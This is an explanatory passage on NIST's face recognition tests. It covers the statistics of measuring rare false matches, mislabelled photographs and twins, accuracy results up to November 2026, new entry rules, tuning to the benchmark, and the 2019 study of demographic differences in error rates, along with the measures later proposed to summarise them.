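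In his 2026 talk, Grother described the tests as independent, free, regular, fast, repeatable, fair, open to developers worldwide, large, statistically robust and extensible. They treat software as a black box, which protects the developer's intellectual property, and they use sequestered photographs. He also called them public and transparent. Anyone can read the methods and results, but outsiders cannot inspect the photographs or check that the names attached to them are right.

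### How many comparisons a rare error takes

Border agencies want false match rates of around one in a million, and it takes a very large test to measure an error that rare. Suppose that an algorithm's true false match rate is p and that a tester makes n independent comparisons of different people. The chance of seeing no false match at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tester sees none, the 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make this outcome only 5% likely:

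(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is almost exact when p is small, and gives the rule of three.

The rule requires three million error-free comparisons to support a claim of one in a million, but these only set an upper limit on the false match rate, and measuring it takes more comparisons. Ten false matches in ten million independent comparisons give a measured rate of one in a million, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in a million. With a hundred false matches in a hundred million comparisons, the interval narrows to between about 0.8 and 1.2 in a million.

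Independent comparisons are hard to obtain. A tester who has one photo each of 2,450 people can form three million pairs, but each person appears in 2,449 of them. Suppose one person's face produces a template close to many others, and the algorithm falsely matches this person with 30 strangers but makes no other mistakes. The measured rate is ten in a million. Without that person it would be zero, and the tester might claim a rate below one in a million. The result therefore depends on whether the sample happens to include such a person.

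Making more pairs from the same faces does not solve this, because the uncertainty that comes from unusual faces depends on the number of faces. Doubling the number of people quadruples the number of pairs but only doubles the number of faces. A tester would need six million people to make three million comparisons in which no face appears twice.

If the 195 billion comparisons in the 2019 experiment had been independent and produced no errors, the rule of three would put a ceiling of one in 65 billion on the error rate. If the tester had used each photo only once, there would have been about 441,500 comparisons and the ceiling would be about one in 147,000. The real limit lies somewhere between those figures. Statisticians usually estimate it by drawing many random samples of people, instead of pairs, and measuring how much the error rate varies between samples.

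### Wrong labels and twins

At a target of one in a million, a handful of pairs can determine the threshold, so a few wrong names can distort it. Suppose that eight of the ten million different-person pairs each really show one person whom the police booked under two names. A good algorithm gives all eight pairs very high scores, so they fill eight of the ten places at or above the threshold and leave only two for pairs of different people. The threshold ends up too high, and the algorithm rejects more same-person pairs. With twenty such mistakes, the algorithm could reach the target only by rejecting ten pairs that it had matched correctly.

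In a chart of searches against 12 million mugshots, Grother pointed out that some pairs of photographs labeled as different people scored as high as true matches. He attributed these scores to label errors and to twins and siblings. By his figures, 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins and another 2.4% are fraternal twins. If a gallery of 12 million mirrored the population, about 84,000 people in it would have an identical twin, although a twin can cause a false match only if the test includes photographs of both twins.

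More accurate software has not solved the problem of telling twins apart. *Challenges for Face Recognition* (Busch, 2025) gives the example of Mei Ngan, a NIST scientist who helps run the tests, and her twin sister. An Idemia algorithm gave their photographs a similarity score that fewer than about one in two million pairs of different people would reach. Grother (2024) listed twins among the unsolved problems, and NIST now has a separate test for them.

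NIST could delete the suspicious pairs, but it would need evidence from outside the test that their labels are wrong. If it deleted every very high-scoring pair labeled as different people, it would remove real false matches along with the label errors, and the answer key would in effect depend on the algorithms being tested.

The opposite filing mistake puts two people under one name. An algorithm that correctly tells them apart is then scored as making a false non-match. If one in every thousand pairs labeled as the same person has this fault, a perfect algorithm will still show an FNMR of about 0.1%, which would have been too small to notice beside the error rates of 2002.

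### Accuracy from 2014 to November 2026

The largest recent gain came before the search test became continuous. In November 2018 NIST announced, based on tests of 127 algorithms from 39 developers, that software had become 20 times better at searching a database between 2014 and 2018. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes the main dataset as 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. Route Fifty's *Facial recognition shows big improvements* (2018) reported the same gain as a 95% cut in errors. ID Tech Wire, another trade publication, put the 2018 failure rate at 0.2%, which implies about 4% in 2014.

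Developers had switched to deep neural networks in those years. Grother's slides cite DeepFace, a network that researchers at Facebook and Tel Aviv University described in 2014. The low error rates still depended on good pictures. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warned that these rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present.

By November 2026, the best verification algorithms performed almost equally well on good photographs. The table lists the leading results from Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*.

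| Photographs compared | Target FMR | Lowest FNMR | Next lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% (four developers) | 0.21% (twelve) |
| Visa photo with border photo | 1 in a million | 0.14% (two) | 0.15% (five) |
| Two border photos | 1 in a million | 0.28% (three) | 0.29% (two) |
| Kiosk photo with border photo | 1 in a million | 3.72% (one) | 3.73% (one) |

The last two rows are less certain than the others. Two months earlier, Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reported CloudWalk leading on border photos, at 0.16%, and a newcomer called Sparktex leading on kiosk photos, at 0.53%. The November article mentions neither result and does not explain the difference. Nearly all the leading algorithms fail on about 4% of genuine travellers at self-service kiosks, where people may not face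 the camera. If the Sparktex figure holds up, one algorithm can match most of the pictures that the others fail on, so wrong labels could not account for most of the failures.

The gap of 0.01 percentage points between the leaders on mugshots means very little to most buyers. It amounts to 100 extra failures in a million same-person comparisons. In a test that size, an algorithm with a true FNMR of 0.20% would fail about 2,000 times, and chance could move the count by about 90 in either direction. The difference between two algorithms is somewhat more certain, because both are tested on the same difficult photographs. But rounding adds doubt, since rates of 0.2049% and 0.2051% would appear as 0.20% and 0.21%. The near tie may also mean that the leaders have reached the limit of the dataset, with many of the remaining errors caused by damaged pictures and wrong names. Nobody outside NIST can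 check this, because the photographs are secret.

Searches separate the algorithms more clearly. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2026) reports that the leading algorithm missed 0.15% of enrolled people in a gallery of more than 10 million, at an FPIR of 0.001. The typical algorithm does much worse, even at a looser FPIR of 0.003. In the September 2026 results, Biometric Update found a median miss rate of 0.61% with 640,000 people in the gallery, 2.58% with six million and 10.34% with 12 million. The median roughly quadrupled as the gallery grew about ninefold to six million, then quadrupled again when the gallery only doubled, so something besides gallery size, such as a different mix of photographs, may have contributed.

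### New rules and new photographs for the search test

When every leading algorithm gets nearly every picture right, the test can no longer rank them. In the 1990s, the FERET researchers made the photographs harder as the software improved, and some developers have asked NIST to do the same. ROC (2024), a vendor formerly called Rank One Computing, urged NIST to add footage from the agency's earlier face-in-video evaluation to the continuous tests. ROC has an interest in this change, since harder pictures would make it easier to distinguish a strong algorithm from its competitors.

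In October 2026 NIST announced new datasets for the search test, with a wider range of cameras, more variation in image quality and longer gaps between photographs. It has not yet published their size or composition, according to Biometric Update. Two of these changes address errors that Grother described in June as still unsolved, those caused by very poor pictures and by long-term ageing. In one of his examples, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of the girls and 22.3% of the boys when it searched for people ten years after they had enrolled as young teenagers.

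NIST also set an entry requirement for the search test. From 30 November 2026, a developer new to that test must first enter the verification test and, with at least one algorithm, achieve an FNMR of 2.5% or less at a false match rate of one in a million when comparing visa photos with border photos. NIST had required some minimum accuracy since 2019 but had not specified it. The new limit is not strict, since the leading algorithms' FNMR is about one-eighteenth of it, but roughly three in ten of the verification algorithms with a result on this measure exceed it.

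The requirement may save NIST from running large searches with weak software, but the search test will no longer cover everyone who wants to enter. If the median miss rate falls in later reports, some of the drop may come from excluding weak newcomers.

Both tests also began requiring software to produce a template in less than two seconds on a specified processor. NIST stopped accepting search algorithms on 30 October to make the changes. The last update before the pause included Cogniti, an Australian company that had not yet entered the verification test. Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition identification tests reopen with new entry rules* pointed out that getting in early gave Cogniti time to meet the new requirement. In the last week of November, Biometric Update's *Biometrics benchmarks and national ID rollouts show where investment matters* still gave Monday 30 November as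 the reopening date, so there were no results on the new photographs yet.

NIST will let existing participants enter the new test immediately instead of waiting out their four months, so buyers should soon have results for many current algorithms on the same new photographs. Comparison with earlier years will be harder, because a higher miss rate in 2027 could simply reflect harder pictures. NIST usually runs only each developer's two newest algorithms on new data, so only recent software would have results in both the old and new series.

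### Whether developers can tune to the test

A developer never sees the hidden photographs, but it sees its error rates on them. It can change its software, enter again, and keep the change only if the rates improve. Over many rounds, the software may come to work better on NIST's photographs than on other people's. Grother and colleagues gave this risk as one of two reasons for NIST's four-month limit, along with the cost of running the tests.

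The limit slows tuning but does not prevent it. A developer that had entered every four months since February 2017 would have had about 30 attempts by November 2026, and Paravision has made 23. If a developer submitted 20 equally good versions to a test with a million independent same-person comparisons and an FNMR of about 0.20%, the luckiest version would typically have about 84 fewer failures than the average one. Its measured FNMR would be nearly 0.01 percentage points lower. The advantage would be smaller in practice because versions of one algorithm tend to fail on the same photographs, but a developer could add to it by deliberately adjusting its algorithm to the kinds of pictures NIST uses.

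Tuning could therefore explain a place in the top tier on mugshots, but not plausibly the twentyfold improvement in searches by 2018, when the search test was not yet open to repeated entries. Under its publication rule, NIST also numbers every version and publishes its results, so a buyer can see how many attempts a developer has made.

The first algorithm that TrueSight Laboratories submitted tied for the lead on both mugshots and visa photos, which suggests that a developer does not need years of feedback from NIST to reach the top. This evidence would be stronger if more were known about the company, whose staff may have learned from the test while working for another entrant. NIST's 2019 rules required entrants to have a substantial web presence, but Biometric Update reported in September 2026 that TrueSight did not appear to have a website.

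Some tuning is also harmless. An algorithm that suits visa photographs in general is useful to a visa office, and the format of those photographs is public. Tuning does harm if the algorithm suits only the visa photographs that NIST holds. The new search datasets will be a good check for this, because no developer has had feedback on them. If the current leaders stay near the top, repeated entries have probably not distorted the rankings much. If developers who have entered many times drop while newer entrants hold their places, buyers will have reason to distrust the older results.

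### The people in the photographs

The people in the FERET pictures had come to sit for a photographer. The continuous tests use photographs that people gave the government for another purpose, or that police took when booking them. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) lists visa photographs and images of child sexual exploitation among its datasets, and NIST has run recent algorithms on photographs of travellers entering and leaving the United States. None of these people agreed to help rank commercial software, and while visa applicants had to supply a picture to get a visa, the children in the abuse images had no choice at all.

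The best defence of the practice is that agencies will use the software on these same kinds of people, who would suffer from its errors if nobody measured them. Volunteers could not easily replace them, because few would have a ten-year-old photograph or a picture from a badly lit kiosk, and measuring rare errors requires enormous numbers of faces. NIST cannot give abuse images to developers, who would break the law in most countries by possessing them, so a test inside government may be the only lawful way to find out whether software can help investigators identify the victims.

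The sequestration rules also limit the intrusion by keeping the photographs at NIST and preventing the algorithms from training on them. Training a commercial product on a photo exposes the person in it to more risk than testing does, because the developer then holds a copy.

Synthetic faces might remove the need for real ones. At the meeting where Grother spoke, Xiaoming Liu of the University of North Carolina presented them as a way to solve the problem of consent in training. Liguori (2026), in *Benchmarking and Evaluation*, summarised Liu's finding as being that synthetic data performs about as well as real data. Replacing real faces is harder in testing, because the false match rate would depend on how often the generator produces lookalikes, which may have little to do with how often real strangers, siblings and twins resemble each other.

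The defence is weaker for the part of the service that benefits companies. NIST tests software free of charge for developers anywhere, including SenseTime, a Chinese company that the US Commerce Department has kept on a trade restriction list since 2019. In 2021 the US Treasury said that a SenseTime subsidiary had developed software that could determine ethnicity, with a particular focus on identifying Uyghurs. A traveller might accept that a border agency needs to test its software but still object to NIST using her photograph to help SenseTime test its own. Accepting developers from any country lets American agencies compare their suppliers with the best in the world, but this benefits the agencies rather than the traveller, who had no say in the matter.

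## 2019: error rates compared across sex, age and country of birth

NIST had reported verification errors by sex, age and race in its continuous tests since 2017, using fairly small sets of mugshots and visa photographs. In December 2019 it published a far larger study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3: Demographic Effects* (NISTIR 8280). In it, Grother and colleagues measured demographic differentials, the differences in error rate between groups of people at the same threshold.

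### The studies that raised the question

In 2011 P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues compared algorithms from NIST's 2006 test by where their developers worked. Algorithms from East Asia were more accurate on East Asian faces, and those from Western countries were more accurate on white faces. A developer's location was a rough guide to the faces used in training. The comparison did not separate false positives from false negatives, so it did not show which error each group would face.

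In 2016, researchers at Georgetown University's law school published *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a report on how American police used face recognition with little regulation. They drew on earlier studies of accuracy, explained where bias could enter, and described how it could affect people the police search for.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the most famous of these studies, *Gender Shades*, in 2018. They tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, and two of the products were wrong for almost 35% of darker-skinned women. Many people cited that figure as evidence that face recognition was biased.

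Grother and colleagues objected that *Gender Shades* had not tested face recognition. A gender classifier takes one photograph and chooses between categories set by its developer. A recognition algorithm scores how alike two photographs are, so the sex, age and race of the people in both can affect the result. It can wrongly match two different people or fail to match two photographs of the same person. A classifier's 35% error rate therefore does not show how often a recognition algorithm makes either mistake.

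The objection is correct, but it does not show that recognition software treated groups equally. NIST itself took the work on gender classifiers as a warning that a person's demographic group can have a sizeable effect on software that processes faces, and that results differ greatly between developers.

### The photographs and their labels

NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, which it estimated were a majority of the industry. Most of the algorithms were commercial prototypes. The FBI, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security supplied four datasets containing 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people.

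| Photographs | Quality | Label for origin |
|---|---|---|
| US police mugshots | High | Race |
| Applications for immigration benefits | High | Country of birth |
| Visa applications | High | Country of birth |
| Travellers entering the United States | Lower | Country of birth |

For three of the datasets, NIST had to use country of birth as a proxy for race. It chose 24 countries that had seen relatively little long-distance immigration, such as Poland, Nigeria and Vietnam, so that a person's birthplace would usually indicate ancestry. The proxy is imperfect because people born in one country can differ widely, and photographers in different countries may work differently. Country of birth is also useful in itself to a border agency, which knows where a traveller was born but usually doesn't know the traveller's race.

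Grother and colleagues published more than 1,200 pages of charts, usually with one chart for each algorithm. They refused to average results across algorithms, which they compared to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. A buyer installs one algorithm, and the average may not describe any algorithm on sale.

### Pairing strangers who resemble each other

Testers had usually measured the false match rate (FMR) by pairing people at random or comparing everyone with everyone else. NIST thought this practice came from fingerprint testing, where relatives and people of the same ancestry do not have noticeably similar ridge patterns. Their faces are often similar, though, so random pairing makes the test too easy.

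Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women from each of 24 countries. Only about one random pair in 48 will share both sex and country. If an algorithm falsely matches 48 in every 100,000 of those pairs and never matches any others, a test with random pairs will give an FMR of one in 100,000. But someone who wants to travel on a stolen passport will look for one that belongs to a person of the same sex and similar age and appearance. For that impostor, the FMR is 48 times the test result.

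NIST therefore paired people by sex, age group and country of birth, in various combinations, using the 195 billion comparisons of immigration application photographs described earlier. Within each country, the FMR was more than ten times higher when people were paired by all three characteristics than when they were paired at random. Homeland Security's researchers had found that the FMR of one leading commercial algorithm rose about a hundredfold when they paired people by age, sex and race.

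Matched pairs also raise the threshold needed for a given false match rate, so the system rejects more genuine users. The Australian foreign ministry accepted this trade-off in the tests it sponsored, which used only same-sex pairs.

To find out which groups the errors affected, Grother and colleagues built tables with the 24 countries along both sides. Each cell gives the FMR for people born in the two countries, for example Polish men against Mexican men. The main tables cover people aged 35 to 50, with separate tables for men and women, so differences in age or sex can't be mistaken for differences between countries. Rates are usually highest on the diagonal, where both people were born in the same country, and countries in the same region form blocks of high rates around it. Rates are also higher between some distant regions with shared ancestry, such as West Africa and the Caribbean.

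### Why one threshold matters

Nearly all face recognition systems apply one threshold to everybody. But many academic studies had set a separate threshold for each group, so that every group had the same false match rate, and then compared the groups' false non-match rates (FNMR). This method hides differences in false match rates at a shared threshold, as the following invented results show. Each group's false matches come from comparisons within that group.

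| Threshold | Group A: FMR | Group A: FNMR | Group B: FMR | Group B: FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 200 in 100,000 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.8% | 10 in 100,000 | 1.1% |

A researcher who fixes the FMR at 10 in 100,000 will use a threshold of 0.60 for group A and 0.70 for group B. The FNMR is then 1.0% for A and 1.1% for B, so the algorithm appears to treat them almost equally, with a slight disadvantage for B.

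A passport gate can use only one of the two thresholds at a time. At 0.60, impostors who use the passport of someone in their own group succeed 20 times as often in group B as in group A. Honest travellers are rejected less often in group B (0.6%) than in group A (1.0%). By using both thresholds, the researcher hid the large difference in false matches and reversed the direction of the small difference in false non-matches.

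On a graph, the error trade-off curves of the two groups could nearly overlap even though the threshold of 0.60 would fall at a different place on each. The curves alone do not show where a threshold falls. Grother and colleagues marked the points that shared a threshold and, for searches, joined them with lines. A long horizontal shift between those points means that the same threshold gives the two groups very different false positive rates.

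In this example, the owner could bring group B's false match rate down to 10 in 100,000 by raising the threshold to 0.70, but honest travellers in both groups would then fail nearly twice as often. The FNMR would rise from 1.0% to 1.8% in group A and from 0.6% to 1.1% in group B. Group B's false match rate would still be ten times group A's.

Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology had suggested giving each group its own threshold. The system might read the traveller's sex, age and nationality from the passport and look up the matching threshold. NIST rejected the idea, partly because impostors would learn which countries' passports had low thresholds, which could create a black market in those passports. The system's owner would also have to work out a threshold for every group, a job that vendors now mostly do.

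### False matches differed by factors of 10 to 100

In most of the algorithms, false positive rates differed between groups, often by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. Rates were generally lowest for people from Eastern Europe and highest for people from East and West Africa and East Asia.

The next table compares two of the more accurate algorithms, one from Imperial College London and one from the Chinese company Yitu. Each comparison is between photos of two different men aged 35 to 50 who were born in the same country. NIST had used mugshots to set each algorithm's threshold so that it gave three false matches in 100,000 comparisons.

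| Both men's country of birth | Imperial: false matches per 100,000 | Yitu: false matches per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| India | 26 | 4.5 |
| Nigeria | 47 | 11 |
| China | 100 | 3.0 |
| Vietnam | 150 | 11 |
| Somalia | 680 | 250 |

These values are approximate, because NIST's charts give them as rounded logarithms. With Imperial's algorithm, the rate for Vietnamese men was about 44 times the rate for Polish men. The rates for women were higher, at about 8 in 100,000 for Polish women, 540 for Vietnamese women and 4,900 (nearly one in 20) for Somali women. Grother and colleagues compared a hundredfold increase to replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one.

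Women had more false matches than men with most algorithms and datasets, usually by a factor of two to five. False matches were also more common among children and the elderly. Software rarely matches a man with a woman, but in the youngest and oldest groups even pairs of opposite sex produced false matches well above the target rate.

On the mugshots, NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that white men had a false match rate of one in 10,000. American Indians had the highest rates. With Imperial's algorithm, American Indian women had 68 times the white men's rate, and American Indian men had 47 times that rate. Wrong identity labels are unlikely to explain the difference, because police fingerprints confirmed each person's identity.

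#### The reversal in algorithms from China

Yitu's algorithm falsely matched Chinese men no more often than Polish men. NIST also found low false match rates on East Asian faces in several other algorithms from China, including Megvii's, Hikvision's and Dahua's. The pattern is similar to the 2011 finding and shows that high false match rates for East Asians are avoidable.

Being based in a region did not guarantee this result. SenseTime and DeepGlint, both Chinese, had the usual high rates across East Asia. Two developers that NIST believed to be South Asian showed no advantage on South Asian faces. Yitu's rates for West Africans were also much lower than Imperial's, which is hard to explain if only the number of local faces in the training data mattered.

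Training data is still a plausible cause. Yitu told a meeting in London in 2017 that it trained on about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. Grother called the results "an encouraging sign that more diverse training data may produce more equitable outcomes". NIST did not test this, which would have required retraining the same algorithm on different sets of faces.

### False non-matches depended on the photograph

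False negative rates usually differed between groups by less than a factor of three. They varied far more between algorithms, from below 0.5% to above 10%, so a buyer would do more harm to every group by choosing a poor algorithm than by ignoring group differences when choosing among good ones.

On mugshots, black people had the lowest false non-match rates, while Asians and American Indians had the highest. With Imperial's algorithm at one strict threshold, the rate was 0.21% for black men, 0.62% for white men and 1.70% for American Indian women. This doesn't fit the common belief that the software fails to recognise black people. Grother and colleagues warned that race might not be the cause, because some groups may have had longer gaps between their photographs.

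When NIST compared application photographs with pictures from the border, people born in Africa and the Caribbean now had the highest false non-match rates. The researchers saw that dark-skinned people were often underexposed in the border pictures because of bright lights behind them. Police photographers, by contrast, had worked since the 1990s to standards that NIST wrote for the FBI, which took account of both dark and light skin.

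The comparison suggests that an agency can reduce false non-matches among dark-skinned travellers by improving its lighting. It does not prove this, because NIST did not measure the pictures' exposure, and police stations and airports differ in other ways. A very tall traveller's picture might also be too dark if the camera points up towards a ceiling light.

The differences in false matches were large even on well-lit, high-quality portraits. An agency that buys good cameras could therefore fix the smaller differences in missed matches without fixing those in false matches.

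NIST also handled uncertainty better than in 2002. For some charts, it recalculated each false non-match rate from 2,000 random resamples of the scores and drew the range that contained 95% of the results, so readers could see which gaps between countries were too small to trust. But it resampled scores instead of people, which can make the range too narrow.

### Searches, and the algorithms that avoided the problem

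According to Grother and colleagues, nobody had published demographic results for one-to-many searches before. They built a gallery of 800,000 white men and 800,000 white women aged 20 to 40, then searched it for people who were in it and people who were not. They repeated the experiment with 500,000 black men and 500,000 black women, and with 800,000 men of each race.

With many algorithms, searches for black women who were not in the gallery produced about ten times as many false positives as searches for the comparison group. These false positives can lead investigators to an innocent person. Among people in the gallery, black men generally had slightly lower miss rates than white men.

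Six developers submitted search algorithms with no detectable differences in false positives between demographic groups: Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and RealNetworks. These were also the algorithms whose false positive rates hardly changed with the size of the gallery. One of them, from NEC, was on many measures the most accurate algorithm that NIST had tested.

Some search algorithms adjust their scores to the gallery, which may also even out the differences between groups. If a probe resembles hundreds of enrolled people fairly closely, the software could lower all of those scores, so that only an unusually close match passes the threshold. A passport gate compares only two photographs, so it has no gallery to adjust to. NIST did not explain how the six algorithms worked, though Idemia had publicly described its own method.

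Making false positive rates equal across groups may raise the miss rate for some of them. Black men usually had lower miss rates, but not with some algorithms from Idemia, Aware and Tevian. Based on the two-group example, we would expect this if the software in effect raised the threshold for a group with many lookalikes. NIST did not investigate the link, and three developers are too few to establish it.

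In police investigations, every search returns the same number of candidates, so the algorithm cannot produce more false candidates for one group than for another. But the scores shown beside the candidates may still be higher for black women, and NIST did not know whether they would influence an examiner. Lookalikes with high scores may also rank above the right person, which could be why searches for black women were less likely than searches for white women to put the right person at the top.

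### What NIST did not measure

Grother and colleagues did not try to explain the differences. They did not relate errors to skin tone, partly because estimating it would have required another algorithm, which might itself work better on some groups than others. The results for people born in Nigeria therefore do not isolate the effect of dark skin. Facial structure, the photographer's equipment and the developer's training data could each have contributed.

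The study also excluded surveillance video and pictures from the internet. NIST had no information about how people had interacted with the cameras, so it could not count people whom a camera failed to capture. The error rates are for fairly good government photographs, and they are weak evidence about blurred pictures from shop cameras, where false negatives at least would probably be much more common.

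### How people read the results

The Security Industry Association, a trade body whose members sell the technology, offered the most favourable reading of NIST's results. Parker's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* (2020) argued that the software worked far better across groups than the press had reported, and that differences were "undetectable" in the most accurate technologies. It cited an analysis by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, with a title that called the best algorithms "neither racist nor sexist".

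NIST used the word "undetectable" only about false positives in the search algorithms of a few developers. In verification, Imperial's algorithm was among the more accurate but still had a 44-fold difference between Polish and Vietnamese men. Even for searches, NIST's charts of scores show Asian, black and white people but not American Indians, who had the highest false match rates in verification.

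NIST also said that the most equitable search algorithms were among the most accurate, but a highly accurate algorithm is not necessarily equitable. It produces few false non-matches, so differences between groups in that error must be small in absolute terms. The rate of false matches, however, depends on the threshold the owner sets, and an algorithm can meet the target rate for white men while missing it badly for everyone else.

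Parker's better point was that large ratios can describe small error rates. Only four of the 116 algorithms that NIST tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. His example was Imperial's algorithm, which had a rate of 0.1% for black women, 0.025% for black men and 0.01% for white men. He left out American Indian women, whose rate in the same chart was 0.68%.

Whether a false match rate of 0.1% is small depends on the task. At a passport gate, one impostor in a thousand would get through, and few travellers are impostors. A search that simply compared the probe with 10,000 black women at that threshold would produce about ten false matches. Agencies therefore set much stricter thresholds for searches, and the ratio between groups' false match rates then determines who receives most of the remaining errors.

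Parker also argued for discounting dramatic ratios by citing NIST's remark that readers are poor at perceiving differences between numbers near 100%. But NIST made that remark to explain why it reports miss rates instead of hit rates, which supports taking the ratios seriously.

His strongest objection concerned Somalia. An algorithm from Tevian had a false match rate of about 1% for Somalis and 0.07% for people from neighbouring Ethiopia. He considered Ethiopia's largest ethnic groups closely related to Somalis, so the fourteenfold gap suggested to him a cause other than ethnicity, such as wrong labels or the way officials took the photographs.

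NIST had considered whether wrong labels explained the high rate among Somalis. People filed under two names could have inflated it, but those errors should not also raise the rate between Somalis and Ethiopians, which was high too. Average scores between Somali men were also high, which a few wrong labels could not cause. Headscarves might have affected the women's results, but the men in the photographs almost never covered their heads. Parker is probably right that ethnicity alone does not explain the Somali figures, but even without Somalia, the rates for Vietnam, China and Nigeria were high.

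Opponents of face recognition drew the opposite conclusion. When NIST published its results, the American Civil Liberties Union said that government scientists had confirmed the bias, and argued that even accurate face recognition would make mass surveillance possible. San Francisco had already banned its city departments from using the technology in May 2019.

The data support the claim of bias for most of the algorithms, including many that were good enough to sell. Parker was right that the data do not show that every algorithm is biased or that the problem is inherent in the technology. Justifying a ban on these grounds would also require evidence about the systems that agencies use. NIST did not measure how often a false match led to a false accusation. Parker's statement that face recognition had never contributed to a mistaken arrest in the United States was proved wrong within the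 year. The surveillance argument does not depend on the error rates, and equal accuracy for everyone would make it stronger.

Both sides wanted a verdict on face recognition in general, which NIST had said the results could not support. NIST advised owners to know their own algorithm and, ideally, to test it on their own photographs. A police force that bought software from NEC could not assume that its error rates would be as even across groups on local photographs as they were in NIST's tests.

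### Which ideas NIST borrowed

NIST took much of its vocabulary from others. Researchers working with the Department of Homeland Security had distinguished "differential performance", a difference in the scores that two groups receive, from "differential outcome", a difference in the decisions after the system applies its threshold. Different scores do no harm if they all fall on the correct side of the threshold. The term "demographic differential" came from a draft report by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the definitions of the error rates came from existing ISO standards.

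Academic researchers had also reached several of the main findings. The Florida group had found more false positives and fewer false negatives for African Americans than for white people, and had warned that trade-off curves hide differences at a fixed threshold. At the University of Texas at Dallas, Jacqueline Cavazos and colleagues, including Phillips, had studied the effect of pairing strangers by race and sex. NIST had also used matched pairs in its continuous reports, so it is hard to tell who influenced whom.

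Those studies were small. The Dallas researchers had photographs of 389 people, the Florida researchers had photographs of about 13,000, and each group tested four algorithms. The Homeland Security study that defined the terms used 363 volunteers and one algorithm. NIST's contribution was to apply the ideas to 189 algorithms and millions of people, report both errors at one threshold for each algorithm, and extend the work to searches. Only a test of that size could show that the six developers' search algorithms and Yitu's verification algorithm were exceptions to a general pattern.

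Grother and colleagues noted that nobody had formally specified how large a differential was tolerable in any biometric application. Developers also had little reason to reduce the differentials, because they entered the tests mainly to lower their overall false negative rates. NIST said it would begin reporting accuracy in a way that encouraged developers to equalise false positive rates. The existing results filled more than 1,200 pages of charts, so this required a few numbers that summarised each algorithm, which NIST and others tried to develop from 2020.

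## 2020 to 2026: reducing many group error rates to a few numbers

NIST's 2019 study included a separate set of charts for each of 189 algorithms. A buyer comparing ten algorithms would have struggled to rank them, because one might make fewer false matches among Kenyan women and another fewer among Chinese men. Starting in 2020, researchers in Switzerland, at NIST, and at a Maryland test laboratory that works for the Department of Homeland Security proposed formulas that reduce a chart of group error rates to one or two numbers.

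Regulators added to the demand in 2021, when the European Union drafted an Artificial Intelligence Act that would require audits of biometric systems for discriminatory effects, and the US Federal Trade Commission told companies to test their algorithms for discrimination. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that there was still no international standard for measuring fairness in biometric systems.

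Some buyers needed to compare only one kind of error. The US General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, worked with researchers on *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024). The study compared only false negative rates because it examined whether online identity checks would keep some groups from government services. A border agency that is also concerned about impostors needs both false negative and false positive rates for every group.

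### Five ways to summarise four error rates

In July 2022 NIST published a draft report for comment, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 8: Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (NISTIR 8429). NIST's *FRTE Demographics* web page now lists five summary measures for each verification algorithm. To see how they work, suppose that at one threshold an algorithm has false match rates (FMRs) of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in 100,000 for four groups.

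Two of the measures divide the worst rate by an average. The arithmetic mean of the four rates is 15 ÷ 4, or 3.75. The product of the four rates is 64, and the geometric mean is the fourth root of that, 2.83.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst rate over best rate | 8 ÷ 1 | 8 |
| Worst rate over arithmetic mean | 8 ÷ 3.75 | 2.13 |
| Worst rate over geometric mean | 8 ÷ 2.83 | 2.83 |
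| Mean absolute log ratio | (0.45 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.45) ÷ 4 | 0.30 |
| Gini coefficient | 46 ÷ (2 × 16 × 3.75) | 0.38 |

To calculate the mean absolute log ratio, the tester divides each group's rate by the geometric mean, takes the base-10 logarithm, drops any minus sign and averages the results. The logarithm of 2 is 0.30, so a typical group in the example has a rate about twice or half the geometric mean. If all groups had the same rate, the measure would be zero.

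The Gini coefficient comes from economics, where statisticians have used it for a century to describe inequality of income. For n groups with error rates x₁ to xₙ, the formula is:

G = sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j ÷ (2 × n² × arithmetic mean)

With four groups there are 16 combinations of i and j, and the differences add up to 46. A coefficient of zero means all groups have the same rate. If one group out of four had all the false matches, the formula would give only 0.75. Howard and colleagues therefore multiply the result by n ÷ (n − 1), which raises 0.75 to 1 and the example's 0.38 to 0.51.

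NIST describes its Gini coefficient as "the mean absolute difference across all groups, divided by the mean". Taken literally, this omits the division by 2 in the formula, so it would give 0.77 in the example and could exceed 1. NIST says elsewhere that its coefficient stays between 0 and 1, so it presumably does divide by 2. It is unclear from this description whether NIST applies the small-sample correction, but for false matches the correction would add only 2%, because NIST uses 50 groups (five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes).

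The choice between the two means has a larger effect. If the worst rate in the example rose from 8 to 80 in 100,000, its ratio to the arithmetic mean would rise only from 2.13 to 3.68, because the higher rate also raises the mean. With four groups, that ratio cannot exceed 4. The ratio to the geometric mean would rise from 2.83 to 15.9. NIST's 2022 draft treated the geometric version as the leading candidate, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*.

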